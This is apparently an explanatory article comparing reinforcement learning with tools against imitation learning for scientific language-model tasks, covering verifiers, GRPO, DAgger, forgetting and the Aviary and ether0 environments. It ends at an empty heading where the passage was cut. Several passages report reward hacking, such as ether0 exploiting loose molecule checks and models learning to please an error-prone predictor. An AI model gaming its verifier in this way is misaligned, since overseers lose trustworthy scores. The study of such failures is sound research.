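# Reinforcement learning with tools for scientific problems, and how it differs from imitating expert examples

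## Scientific tasks, tools and the two ways of training

Reinforcement learning with tools is a method of training language models on scientific problems. The model attempts each problem many times, and during each attempt it can use outside programs such as a code interpreter, a chemical database or a physics simulator. A checking procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the ones that scored well. The main alternative is imitation, in which the model trains on worked solutions written by people or other models. Developers often combine the two, using a short stage of imitation (a warm start) before reinforcement learning.

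### Models, tools and scores

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, called the context. The software running the model picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, so a language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities. Because tokens are picked at random, the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Reinforcement learning depends on this variation because it needs better and worse attempts to compare.

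On its own, such a model can only write text. A *tool call* is text the model writes in an agreed format to name an outside program and its inputs. The surrounding software then pauses the model, runs the program and adds the output to the context, and the model continues from there. According to *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), chemists want models to use tools because a model's parameters cannot store every measured property of every compound or carry out the exact calculations that many questions require.

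A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. A *verifier* is a procedure that gives a rollout a numerical score, called the reward. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used about the simplest verifier there is to train a model to solve mathematics problems with code. The reward was 1 if the final answer was equivalent to the known one and −1 if it was not. A verifier can also be a test program, a simulation, a laboratory measurement or a second model that grades the work. An *environment* consists of the task, its tools, its rules for ending an attempt and its verifier.

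The choice of verifier largely determines what training improves. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, describes an early example in *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The first ChatGPT reward was based on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It encoded something like "be a friendly assistant" and did not measure whether mathematics was correct, and Fedus attributes the early versions' weakness at mathematics to this.

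Because attempts vary, a reported score should also state how many the model gets. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task in one attempt, its chance is about 65% in ten independent attempts and almost 100% in a hundred. Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues (2024), in *Aviary*, note that such figures assume something can pick out the correct attempt. Without that, one can take a majority vote among the answers, but the gains from voting level off sooner. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at large k measures its *coverage*, the set of tasks it can solve at all.

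### A chemistry question, line by line

Dariani and colleagues print a complete rollout from one of their trained models, a version of the open model Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The model's task is to find the identifier for (5-bromo-2-methoxyphenyl)methanol in PubChem, a public database that gives every compound a number, and then use that identifier to get the compound's molecular weight.

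The rollout opens with the model's reasoning that the task requires the compound's PubChem identifier, so the next step is to look it up by name. The model then makes its first tool call, a short structured record containing the name of a function, `get_compound_CID`, and one argument, the compound's name. The tool server runs the lookup and appends only a number, 612298. The model writes that it can now use the identifier to request the molecular weight, and its second tool call passes 612298 to the molecular-weight function. The server appends 217.06. The last line, marked as the answer, gives the molecular weight as 217.06 g/mol.

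The model generated all of this except the two returned values. Training skips those values, so the model practices choosing queries and using the results, but not predicting what a database will return.

The question is a useful example because the second call depends on the first. The number 612298 does not appear in the question and, as Dariani and colleagues remark, nobody could guess it, so the model must read it from the first result to write the second call. Errors carry over in the same way. If the first lookup had returned another compound's identifier, the second would have run without an error message and returned that compound's weight.

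A model can also find the compound's weight without the database by adding up the atomic masses in its formula, C₈H₉BrO₂, which gives 217.06. A verifier that checks the stated weight would count that rollout as a success, but one that checks the tool calls would not.

The question comes from the harder chemistry portion of ChemToolBench, a collection of chemistry and materials questions. Each question in this portion needs two to six dependent tool calls (3.15 on average). Every question has a reference chain, a validated list of the correct calls with their arguments and the values they returned.

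### What each method does with the question

For imitation, Dariani and colleagues turn the reference chain into a finished rollout: some reasoning, the first call, its result of 612298, more reasoning, the second call, its result of 217.06, and an answer in a full sentence. Training then raises the probability of each token the model should have written, given the correct text before it. When the second call needs its argument, the correct continuation is 612298, which is already in the context. After three passes through 1,394 such examples, the model has practiced carrying a returned value into the next call many times, but it has not attempted any problems itself. No tool runs during this stage, and the text before each token is always correct because the reference chains contain only successful calls.

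In reinforcement learning, the model starts with only the question. It produces five rollouts using the real tools, and a program compares the calls in each rollout with the reference chain and gives a score from −1 to 1. The score falls when a rollout omits a reference call or makes a call that is not in the chain. A call with the wrong argument counts as wrong.

Five invented rollouts show the arithmetic. Two make exactly the two correct calls and score 1 each. A third makes both calls but also looks up a property nobody asked for, and scores 0.6. A fourth gets the first call right but leaves a digit out of the identifier in the second, and scores 0. The fifth calculates the correct weight from the atomic masses without using the tools, and scores −1. The average is 0.32. Training makes the three rollouts above that average more likely and the two below it less likely. The score of 0 doesn't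 identify the missing digit as the error, so the correct first call in that rollout becomes less likely along with the faulty second one.

This kind of score also misses anything the program does not check. The model's instructions require a final sentence with every quantity requested in the question. The printed rollout gives the weight but omits the identifier, which was arguably requested too. It would still earn full marks, because its calls match the reference chain exactly and the program never examines the answer.

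So far, reinforcement learning looks worse than imitation. Both methods here use the same reference chain, but imitation trains the model on each of its tokens, while the reward reduces it to one number per rollout. In the experiments of Dariani and colleagues, imitation alone did better than reinforcement learning alone. This leaves the question of what a model can learn from a reward that it cannot learn from the reference chain, and what the drawbacks are.

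Part of the answer may be that a model working with live tools makes mistakes, gets error messages back, and can earn reward by recovering from them. A chain of successful calls never shows how to recover. Feng and colleagues argue more broadly that models trained on curated solutions often fail outside the patterns of those solutions and do not learn to judge when a tool is worth using.

Another possible advantage is that a verifier can score an attempt without a worked solution to compare it with. The ChemToolBench score needs one, but an answer check needs only the answer, and a laboratory measurement can score a proposal even when nobody knows the answer yet. This matters more in the physical sciences than in chemistry exercises, because the published record is inconsistent and incomplete. Fedus told The Cognitive Revolution about a physical property whose published values spanned many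 orders of magnitude. At best, a model trained on those values can reproduce the spread. Researchers also seldom publish negative results, so a model that learns from papers gets few examples of reasonable ideas that failed.

Somebody has to run and check every attempt. For a database lookup, this costs almost nothing. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate is nearly free and often immediate, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but they cannot simply be applied in a field where one score takes weeks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) makes the same distinction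 using materials science: a proof checker can determine whether a formal proof is valid, but someone has to make and measure a new material to find out whether it superconducts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

### History

In December 2024 the San Francisco organisation FutureHouse released Aviary, a set of five environments for tool-using models. Three were scientific: manipulating DNA constructs for cloning, answering questions from research papers, and proposing mutations to make a protein more stable. Narayanan and colleagues trained a small open model in Aviary by expert iteration, a method between reinforcement learning and imitating expert examples, in which the model repeatedly imitates its own successful rollouts. The untrained model had no successes to imitate, so they first trained it on other examples.

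DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed in 2025. Dariani and colleagues credit it with producing strong reasoning in a single model almost entirely through reinforcement learning on checkable answers. ReTool, also from 2025, added code execution to the rollout. Each time the model finishes a block of code, a sandbox runs it and returns the output or error message.

Periodic Labs brought large reinforcement learning runs to physical science. Fedus founded it in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind, and they raised $300 million to build laboratories whose experiments would supply the reward. Periodic released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. According to DeepTech深科技's *OpenAI前高管用Kimi训出万亿参数模型，部分能力超GPT-6，已接入材料实验室* (2026), Periodic started from the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters,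 and used about 1,300 Nvidia H200 processors at the peak of training. A single rollout can last more than an hour. Neon uses X-ray diffraction patterns to identify the crystalline phases a synthesis has produced. This is narrower than the founders' plan, and Periodic is still working towards having Neon choose the next experiment.

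## What the model learns from an example and what it learns from a reward

In both imitation and reinforcement learning, each training step adjusts the model's parameters to make it slightly more or less likely to write a particular piece of text. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how much each piece counts. These differences explain most of what reinforcement learning can and cannot do.

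### The two objectives

Call the question x and the tokens of an expert's solution y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The policy π gives the t-th token a probability π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where the bar means "given the question and the expert's earlier tokens". Imitation adjusts the parameters to make this loss small:

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum Σₜ has one term for each token the model should write itself, so tool outputs contribute nothing. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The terms are large where the expert did something this model rarely does, and training changes the model most there. The probability of the whole solution y is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so L equals −log π(y | x).

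Reinforcement learning has no expert solution. The model writes a rollout y, the verifier scores it, and training moves the parameters in the direction

g = average of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The average is taken over rollouts from the current model. ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that increases the quantity after it fastest. A(x, y) is the *advantage*, or how much better the rollout scored than the average attempt at the same task. The update makes a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The resulting average direction is called the policy gradient.

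If A is 1 and y comes from a file of expert solutions, the second formula describes the first method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) explain how the two objectives differ. Imitation trains on text from a fixed outside source, while reinforcement learning trains on text the model generates itself. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failed attempts, which imitation does not do.

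### Imitating one's own successes

The connection is closest when the verifier gives only a yes or a no. Let p be the probability that a rollout on a given question succeeds, which is the sum of π(y | x) over all successful rollouts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what training does if it maximises log p. A standard identity from calculus says that ∇π(y | x) equals π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x). It follows that

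∇ log p = ∇p / p = Σ [π(y | x) / p] · ∇ log π(y | x)

with the sum running over successful rollouts only. The fraction in brackets is the probability of getting rollout y given that the attempt succeeded. The right-hand side is therefore the imitation gradient averaged over the model's own successes. Someone who samples from the model, keeps the correct solutions and trains on them as if an expert had written them is, on average, climbing the logarithm of the success probability.

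Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, the probability that the model solves a question, rather than log p. The two gradients point the same way on a single question, but they weight questions differently. If the model solves one question 1% of the time and another 50% of the time, ordinary reinforcement learning gives both a weight of 1, whereas maximising log p gives them weights of 100 and 2. The popular algorithm GRPO falls in between, with weights of about 10 and 2.

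Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings, because a flexible enough model will put all its probability on correct answers under any of them. Tajwar and colleagues found in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the choice matters a great deal in practice. When they trained a small model to navigate mazes, their approximation to log p with 4 rollouts per maze beat a standard method that maximises p with 128. Their method changes one line of code, dividing by the number of successful rollouts instead of the total number.

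Imitation can also be rewritten as reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) does this with a reward that is 1 if the model's text matches the expert's exactly and 0 otherwise, with each match weighted by one over its probability under the model. A correct solution by another route therefore gets a reward of 0. The aims of the two methods still overlap when all the examples are correct. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that imitation then raises a lower bound on the success probability. The proof uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the model's probability for a solution divided by that solution's probability under the process that wrote the examples. The two sides are equal only at u = 1, so the bound loosens as the model moves away from the source of its examples.

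### One task, two ways of solving it

For example, suppose that experts solve a type of stoichiometry problem by hand, and that the model gets the right answer 40% of the time when it follows their method, because it makes arithmetic mistakes. If it writes a short script instead, it is right 80% of the time. At the start it writes a script in 5% of attempts and works by hand in the other 95%, so its overall success rate is 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%.

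All the expert examples show the work done by hand. Training the model to imitate them pushes the probability that it uses the script towards zero, and its success rate settles at 40%, slightly below where it began.

The model now trains on its own successes. Of every 100 attempts, about 38 succeed by hand and 4 with the script, so the script accounts for 9.5% of the successes but only 5% of the attempts. A model that learns to reproduce this mixture will write the script 9.5% of the time. Each round of training doubles the odds in favour of the script, because the script succeeds twice as often as working by hand. The script is used in 63% of attempts after five rounds and 98% after ten, when the overall success rate is above 79%.

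The example favors reinforcement learning by holding the two success rates fixed. In practice, imitation would also improve the model's arithmetic by hand, perhaps to well above 40%. Imitation also does better if the expert's method is the better one and the model almost never tries it. If the model would use that method once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of eight rollouts has less than a 0.1% chance of containing it, and there's nothing for the reward to reinforce. Imitation can teach the method from a few hundred examples. Davis and Recht argue more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the policy gradient will help.

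### Scoring rollouts against each other

To compute an advantage, the training program needs an estimate of how well the model usually does on the task. Older methods train a second network to predict this. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) instead samples several rollouts of the same task and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

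Here Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

If only one rollout had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65 and each failure's −0.38. With seven successes, each success would get +0.38 and the single failure −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, which becomes a serious problem on hard scientific tasks.

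Subtracting the mean reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. This holds for any fixed baseline, because probabilities add up to one, which makes the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own rollouts zero. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes the objective from p to a function close to the arcsine of √p, and they don't know of a good justification for that function.

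The formula also works for partial credit. The five invented chemistry rollouts described earlier, with scores of 1, 1, 0.6, 0 and −1, get advantages of about +0.90, +0.90, +0.37, −0.42 and −1.75. Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage.

### Errors that build up

Expert examples don't show how to recover from mistakes, so a model trained on them tends to follow one mistake with another. It hasn't practised what to do after it causes an error message, looks up the wrong compound or sets up a simulation that doesn't converge.

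Even a small error rate per step makes an error likely in a long rollout. A model that makes an error on 2% of its steps completes 67% of 20-step attempts without one, but only 36% of 50-step attempts. If every step after the first error is also wrong, an average of 3.7 steps are wrong in a 20-step attempt and 18.8 in a 50-step attempt, about five times as many.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell turned this into a general bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Let T be the number of steps and ε the model's error rate in situations taken from the expert's own runs. Let J be the total cost of a run, with each step costing at most 1. Then

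J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound has one factor of T because an error can happen at any step, and another because a single error can spoil up to T steps. For ε = 0.02, the extra cost is at most 8 over 20 steps. Over 50 steps the bound is 50, so it rules nothing out. On some problems the cost does grow quadratically, so no proof can improve the bound in general.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The model is first trained on expert runs in the usual way. It then attempts the task itself, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation the model got into. These corrections join the dataset, the model trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The bound becomes

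J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

where ε is now an error rate in situations that the model itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1 the middle term is 0.4 for 20 steps and 1 for 50, so it grows in proportion to length. But u is small only when mistakes can be repaired. A wrong query to a database costs one more query. If a wrong step in a synthesis uses up the only sample, u can be as large as T and DAgger offers no improvement.

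Reinforcement learning also trains the model in situations that its own choices lead to in each rollout, but no expert supplies the right action. The model has to find by chance a way to recover from a mistake, and the final reward has to be good enough to show that the recovery was worthwhile.

More recent theory has weakened the case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss that language models use. They assumed that the model can represent the expert's behaviour and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, if the reward for a whole attempt has a fixed maximum, as a yes/no reward does, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the task. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate.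 They also proved that, without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections cannot improve on this result.

How well imitation works therefore depends heavily on whether the model can represent the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that when it can't, the errors of next-token training do grow with the length of the sequence. They also proved that no objective built from separate per-token losses can avoid this. Their examples include a small model that learns from a much stronger one and an expert who acts on information the learner can't see. Both are common in science. A chemist who writes up a solution may have ruled out three other approaches from experience without mentioning them, and a model that sees only the write-up can't reliably reproduce that choice.

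*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) reports direct evidence that language models drift in this way. It represented models' attempts at multi-step tasks as points in a numerical space, and these points moved further from the expert's as each attempt went on.

### How much one attempt can teach

Information theory puts a number on how much less a reward tells the model than a worked solution does. A yes/no result that comes out "yes" with probability p carries

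−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit of information per attempt on average, when the model succeeds half the time. This falls to 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%, because the model almost always fails and the trainer rarely learns anything new from the result.

By contrast, a worked solution of 500 tokens carries around 500 bits if the model gives the tokens an average probability of about one half. At a 1% success rate, the model would need more than 6,000 rollouts to get that many bits from the reward.

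The comparison exaggerates the advantage of examples, since many of the 500 bits describe the expert's wording and don't affect whether the answer is right, while the reward's fraction of a bit is entirely about success. A reward that gives partial credit also carries more information than a plain yes or no. Even so, the gap is wide enough to matter. Tajwar and colleagues trained one image classifier on the correct labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and told another only whether its guesses were right. The first improved steadily, but the second made no real progress when it started from a low success rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image. This test favoured imitation because each photograph has a single correct label, so the second classifier had no better solution to discover.

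### Methods in between

Several methods combine the model's own attempts with richer feedback than a reward provides.

| Method | Who writes the solution | Feedback | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The expert | Every token | There are none |
| DAgger | The model | The expert's choice at every step | The expert corrects them |
| On-policy distillation | The model | A stronger model's probabilities for every token | Tokens the stronger model finds unlikely lose probability |
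| Expert iteration | The model | Success or failure | The trainer discards them |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | The model | One advantage per rollout | They lose probability |

Expert iteration, which Narayanan and colleagues used in Aviary, is the form of imitation closest to reinforcement learning. The model in the stoichiometry example learned this way, by imitating its own successes round after round. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in this group and explains why they are stable. The log-probability of a failed rollout can fall without limit, so training that keeps lowering it for old failures can wreck the model. Without failures in the data, the objective has an upper bound. However, the model then learns nothing from a failure beyond its absence, and its successes go out of date during a long round.

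In on-policy distillation, a smaller "student" model produces the rollouts, and a stronger "teacher" model computes its own probabilities for the next token at each step. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets feedback on every token, as in imitation, but in situations it reached itself. The teacher must already be good at the task, so the method is better suited to passing on an existing ability than to creating a new one.

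*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a looser scheme in which the teacher only shapes the reward. The student earns credit for a correct answer, for using the same set of tools as the teacher in any order, and for making only calls that run without an error. The team designed this reward after two simpler ones failed with small models. A student rewarded only for the final answer stopped using its tools, while one rewarded for strictly matching the teacher's sequence of calls used them but made many invalid calls.

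DAgger needs changes before it suits a model with tools. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) points to two assumptions that come from robotics and no longer hold. The first is that the expert can judge each action immediately, but it often takes several more steps to see whether a tool call was right. The second is that the expert is always right, but a teacher model makes mistakes. The paper's method lets the student finish, then reviews the whole attempt to find the first error. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* has the student begin an attempt and the expert complete it, so that the examples show how to continue from a point the student has reached.

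*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes student and teacher steps within each rollout. On software engineering tasks, models of 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way beat those trained by imitation, GRPO or on-policy distillation. So reinforcement learning may not be the best way to deal with compounding errors where a capable teacher is available and cheap to consult, and the case for using it is strongest on tasks that have no such teacher.

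### Why practice helps when it adds no data

A model that samples from itself cannot create new information about the world, so it's not obvious how training on those samples could work better than learning directly from the original data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, studied this question in a case where the verifier adds no outside information. They trained models to summarise posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. One version learned directly from the pairs. For the other, they first trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the summariser write 25 new summaries per post, and trained it on the ones that the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

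Under ideal conditions, the two routes provably lead to the same model. In practice, the second route won by 10 to 12 percentage points when GPT-4o compared the summaries, although both routes used the same human data, starting model and optimiser. Extra training steps didn't explain the gap, and neither did the number of posts, since nearly tripling it barely changed the result.

The explanation that survived Swamy and colleagues' tests is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, and a simple rule takes less data to learn than a complicated skill. Once the reward model has learned the rule, reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that score well under it, while direct training has to search among all policies. To test this, they removed the difference in difficulty in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which are about as hard to judge as to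 write, and the advantage shrank to about one point at best. They then replaced human preferences with a score that counts the words shared with a reference summary, and the advantage disappeared. To learn that score, a reward model has to learn the reference text, and a model that has learned the text can copy it out.

These experiments concern summaries, so extending their results to science takes some argument. Many scientific tasks do meet the condition that an answer is easier to check than to find. For example, testing a proposed crystal structure against a diffraction pattern is much simpler than finding the structure. A verifier often already exists, so it doesn't have to be learned from data. A simulator or an instrument also adds outside information, which the reward model for summaries could not do. These two advantages should make the case for reinforcement learning stronger than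 it was for summaries.

The ChemToolBench reward used by Dariani and colleagues looks more like the word-counting score, because anyone who has the reference chain already has the solution. This may partly explain why imitation alone performed better there.

### What the model keeps

Training on a new task can damage abilities that a model already had. To compare the two methods, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The models trained with GRPO learned the new task and kept almost all of their old abilities. Those trained by imitation reached similar scores on the new task but lost much more, especially in mathematics.

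The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It is zero when each output has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. In a small test with handwritten digits, it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it accounted for 71%.

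Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it can only reinforce what the model already does. In the digit test, the network had to tell even numbers from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for any even image. A network that already answers "4" for an image of a 4 doesn't need to change. An imitation dataset might label the same image "8", which is equally correct but trains the network to replace a good answer with an arbitrary one. Expert solutions in science can likewise train a model to replace a working approach with another that is no better.

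Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from failures reduces forgetting. On the chemistry questions, a version of reinforcement learning that ignored failed rollouts caused as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that learned from failures written by another model caused as much forgetting as imitation. They concluded that training on its own text protected the model. In contrast, a 2025 study by Song Lai and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning but credited the negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested only models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and leave open whether the pattern holds for the largest ones.

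Imitation can avoid this damage. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the digit network on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Imitating the outputs of a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning preserved old abilities just as well as reinforcement learning did. A laboratory can therefore run the resource-intensive search once, then use ordinary examples to teach other models what it found.

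## Building a scientific task that can be scored automatically

Even when an answer is easy to check, someone has to build the checker and the rest of the environment before training can begin. Seemingly minor choices, such as the reward for admitting uncertainty, affect what the model learns.

### The parts of an environment

Narayanan and colleagues gave all of Aviary's environments one mathematical form, the language decision process. It adapts a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything about its situation (a partially observable Markov decision process) to an agent that acts by writing text. It has eight components:

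(V, S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ)

V is the alphabet, which in Aviary is all Unicode characters. S is the set of environment states. The actions A and the observations O are strings of characters from V. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and Z determines what the model observes in the new state. R(s, a) is the reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

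A restriction enzyme is a protein that cuts DNA at a particular short sequence. Suppose the task is to count the fragments that one such enzyme produces from a given piece of DNA. The starting state contains the DNA sequence and the installed software. The model's first action is the text of a call to the tool `enzyme_cut`, with the DNA sequence and the enzyme's name as arguments. The environment simulates the cutting, adds the fragments to its state and returns a description of them as the observation. The model counts the fragments and calls `submit_answer`, which ends the attempt and produces the reward.

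The state contains much more than the observation the model receives. When a tool runs code, the state includes the machine's files, installed package versions and hardware, while the observation is only the printed message. Two identical attempts can therefore end differently if somebody updated a package in between.

Only requests to outside tools count as actions in this definition; reasoning is part of the policy. Aviary's step limits (18 for literature questions and 10 for everything else) therefore restrict how often the model can use its tools, but not how much it reasons. An attempt that reaches the limit ends without an answer.

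NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes the two main functions in an Aviary environment. `reset` sets up the task and returns the first observation and the list of tools. `step` carries out an action and returns the new observation, the reward and whether the attempt has finished or run out of steps. The developer also decides how much of the past the model sees. Edison Scientific, a company spun out of FutureHouse, trains a model to analyse biological data in a notebook, a document that combines code with its output. Because notebooks can outgrow the model's context, the model sees only the original instruction, its own earlier actions and the current notebook.

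### Aviary's scientific environments

The cloning environment has tools for planning how to cut, copy and join pieces of DNA. Its 500 training questions come from SeqQA, a set of textbook-style problems. Narayanan and colleagues deliberately did not adapt the tools to the questions. For example, SeqQA numbers the positions in a sequence from 1, but the tools number them from 0, so a model that copies a position from a tool's output is off by one. Training can teach the model to add one, but some of the rise in its score will then come from learning SeqQA's conventions rather than from getting better at biology.

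In the literature environment, the answer to each question is in a specific passage of a research paper. One question is which of several gene editors most efficiently introduces a particular mutation into human T cells. The model can search a local collection of papers, gather relevant passages, draft an answer and signal that it is finished. The training collection has 18,955 papers for 149 questions, so finding the right paper takes considerable searching. Two of the tools call a language model, so the same request can return different text on different attempts.

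Both environments use multiple-choice questions and give a reward of 1 for the correct option, −1 for a wrong one and 0.1 for "insufficient information". If the model's best guess is right with probability p, the average reward for answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is more than 0.1 only when p is above 0.55, so a model that maximises the reward will answer when it is more than 55% sure and otherwise abstain. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 would move the threshold to 75%.

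The protein environment scores answers with Rosetta, a program for modelling proteins, instead of an answer key. The model proposes three to seven mutations to make a given protein more stable, using tools that describe the protein's bonds, distances and structure. Rosetta then estimates how the mutations change the energy of folding. A negative change means a more stable protein and earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. A slightly negative estimate therefore earns as much as a strongly negative one, so the model has no incentive to look for big improvements.

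### Checks that run on a computer

Verifiers differ in cost by many orders of magnitude. The times below are rough, apart from the one for the protein measurement.

| Verifier | Example | Time per score | If the same answer is scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | Multiple-choice question | Far less than a second | Same score |
| Program that checks a property | Chemical formula of a proposed molecule | Less than a second | Same score |
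| Predictive model or simulator | Solubility of a proposed molecule | Less than a second to hours | Usually the same score, with the same error |
| Grading model with a rubric | Long research report | Seconds to minutes | Score may change |
| Physical measurement | Amount of protein produced | About a day | Results typically vary by 17% |

Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used the three cheapest kinds to train ether0, another FutureHouse model, on 640,730 chemistry problems. ether0 has no tools during its attempts. All the chemistry software is in the verifier. The basic reward is

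reward = format × accuracy

where each factor is 0 or 1, so a correct molecule in the wrong format earns nothing.

Matching a known answer takes some care even in simple cases. ether0 writes molecules in SMILES, a notation that uses letters and symbols, and one molecule can have many valid spellings. For example, CCO and OCC are both ethanol. To score a predicted reaction product, the verifier converts the answer and the reference to a standard spelling before comparing them. It does not check how the model reached the answer, so a lucky guess earns full credit.

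The same method can reuse old laboratory work. No program accurately predicts a molecule's scent or toxicity, so the ether0 team turned published measurements of such properties into multiple-choice questions. Checking an answer then requires no new experiment, but somebody must already have measured the molecule. These questions make up only about 2.5% of the dataset. With four options, random guessing still earns the reward a quarter of the time.

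A program that checks a property needs no reference answer. If the task is to propose a molecule with the formula C₂H₆O, both ethanol and dimethyl ether are correct, and the chemistry library RDKit can confirm either by counting atoms. But atom counts don't show whether a molecule could exist. ether0's verifier breaks the proposal into its rings and the small groups around each atom, and requires every piece to have appeared in a molecule from its source databases. Narayanan and colleagues found this check essential after the model had learned to exploit looser ones. However, the check also rejects any molecule with a new ring system, which chemists in some projects are trying to find.

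For other tasks, the verifier relies on a prediction. In one, ether0 must make a molecule more or less soluble in water while preserving part of its structure, and a neural network called KDESol estimates the new solubility. In another, ether0 must propose a reaction that produces a target molecule from ingredients on sale. The verifier looks up the ingredients in suppliers' catalogues and uses the Molecular Transformer, a model that predicts reaction products, to check whether the reaction would produce the target.

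Such a verifier is only as accurate as its predictions. On a separate test of predicting reaction products, the Molecular Transformer was right 64.1% of the time, while ether0 reached 70%. The Molecular Transformer is probably more accurate on the reaction-design targets, which the team built from well-established reaction types, but it will still sometimes reject a reaction that works or accept one that doesn't. Running it again doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake each time. Over many training steps, the model being trained can learn to produce the molecules that the Molecular Transformer overrates.

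### Grading with a rubric

A literature review or a research plan has no single answer to match and no property for a program to compute. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* argues that training on short, easily checked questions doesn't prepare a model to write such long answers. It instead gives a grading model a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each question. The rubrics change during training, as searches turn up new information and comparisons between the model's answers reveal new differences. With a fixed rubric, all the rollouts in a group may eventually satisfy every criterion, and the model then stops learning from that question.

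A rubric can check whether a report cites its sources or covers a competing explanation, but it can't establish that a new scientific claim is true. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes this point about language models used as judges and adds that their two kinds of error have different consequences. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so wrongly rejecting one may lose a discovery. Wrongly accepting an invalid solution takes up the time of human experts, who can review only some of what the judge accepts.

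*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found only nine that complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to test to revised hypothesis. In seven of them, a program or another mechanical check completes the cycle. Only CAMEO, a 2020 system for optimising materials that predates the current generation of language models, was externally validated by a physical experiment.

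### Measurement in a laboratory

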